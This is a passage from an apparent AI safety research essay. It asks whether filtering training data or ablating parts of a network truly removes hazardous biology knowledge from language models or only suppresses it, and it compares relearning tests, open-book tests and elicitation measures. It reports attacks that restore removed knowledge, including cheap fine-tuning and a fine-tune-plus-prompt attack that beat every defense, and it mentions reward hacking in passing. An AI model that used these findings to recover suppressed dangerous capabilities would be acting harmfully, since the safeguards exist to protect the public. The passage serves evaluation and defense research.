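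All the models improved on WMDP's biology questions, but the filtered ones still ended noticeably below the unfiltered model. Because always picking the longest option gets 46% of the original questions right, the researchers also tested on a subset that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that redirects a model's internal activity on harmful text, but it restored none of the filtered models' knowledge. We would expect that difference if filtering left the knowledge absent and circuit breaking only suppressed it.

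Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens, whereas this one had not fully recovered after 305 million. The experiments differ in size, subject and attack settings, but the main reason for the gap is probably how they measured recovery. The 305-million-token experiment required the model to answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi's required it only to predict the text of medical papers. When their filtered models passed this PubMed test, they had still not recovered on medical questions. The number of tokens a filtered model can withstand is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test defined recovery.

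A filtered model's resistance to relearning also has limits. *Deep Ignorance* reports an attack that took about 17 hours on two processors, and predicts that good training data will be a bigger obstacle than computing power. An attacker who has the removed data can sometimes reverse filtering cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports restoring nearly all the performance that filtering had removed, even at 3 billion parameters, for at most about $80 of computing time.

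Filtering may also work better on knowledge than on behavior. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. This is another reason to expect relearning speed to be less informative for reward hacking.

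### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

*Deep Ignorance* also introduced 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model had to answer from memory, while in the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book test because, although they lacked the facts, they could still read a passage and use it. Models treated with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt.

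The open-book result is a weakness of filtering for developers, and a successfully localized model would probably share it after ablation. The result also suggests another way for researchers to tell absence from active resistance. A network that merely lacks some facts should use a passage about them as well as the never-trained reference does. If it can't use the passage but reads other technical subjects normally, its training has probably interfered with the subject itself. Glarou and Jaggi did not report an open-book test, but their models' extremely high loss on medical papers suggests the models might fail one.

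### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The amount of training an ability requires can help show whether fine-tuning elicits something already stored or teaches something new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this amount by the number of parameters fine-tuning may change. The researchers train only randomly chosen parameters and measure how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one they can close.

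Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. For example, if a pretrained model scored 40% on a task and full fine-tuning raised that to 80%, training 100 parameters might raise it to 60%. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

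At 16 bits each, 100 trained parameters can hold at most 200 bytes, about the length of a long sentence. That is far too little to store a new body of knowledge, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its frozen parameters. The argument is weaker for larger numbers of parameters. Ten thousand can hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of text, so training them to reach 95% of full performance could also have taught the model something new.

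The same approach could test a localized model. After ablation, a researcher would train the same small number of parameters in the reduced network and in a never-trained reference. If training 100 parameters restored much of the reduced network's virology knowledge but taught the reference little, the ablation had only suppressed that knowledge. The reference is needed because some of the gap may come from unfamiliar question formats, which any capable model can learn with very few parameters.

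The results are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters or training method might need fewer. They also don't set a fixed threshold between eliciting and teaching, and the paper calls the approach only "a potential route" to telling them apart.

Later work measures information instead of parameters, using excess description length (EDL), the total excess loss during fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to unlock much of a model's performance. Donoway and colleagues describe two controls. Teaching models a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information needed to learn a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels at random reduced EDL to nearly zero, so EDL doesn't simply measure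 how much training was done.

Neither control covers a model that starts out actively wrong. Suppose we fine-tune the largest DETER model until it matches the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, and compute its EDL. Its loss starts 8.04 nats per token above that target, so the first step of 40,960 tokens contributes about 330,000 nats, compared with about 8,600 for the filtered model. DETER's EDL would be far larger, but much of it may come from undoing the suppression, whether or not the model stores any medical knowledge. A large EDL therefore can't show that an ability was absent, although a small one is good evidence that it was already present. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so a reduced network and its reference should be trained with the same one.
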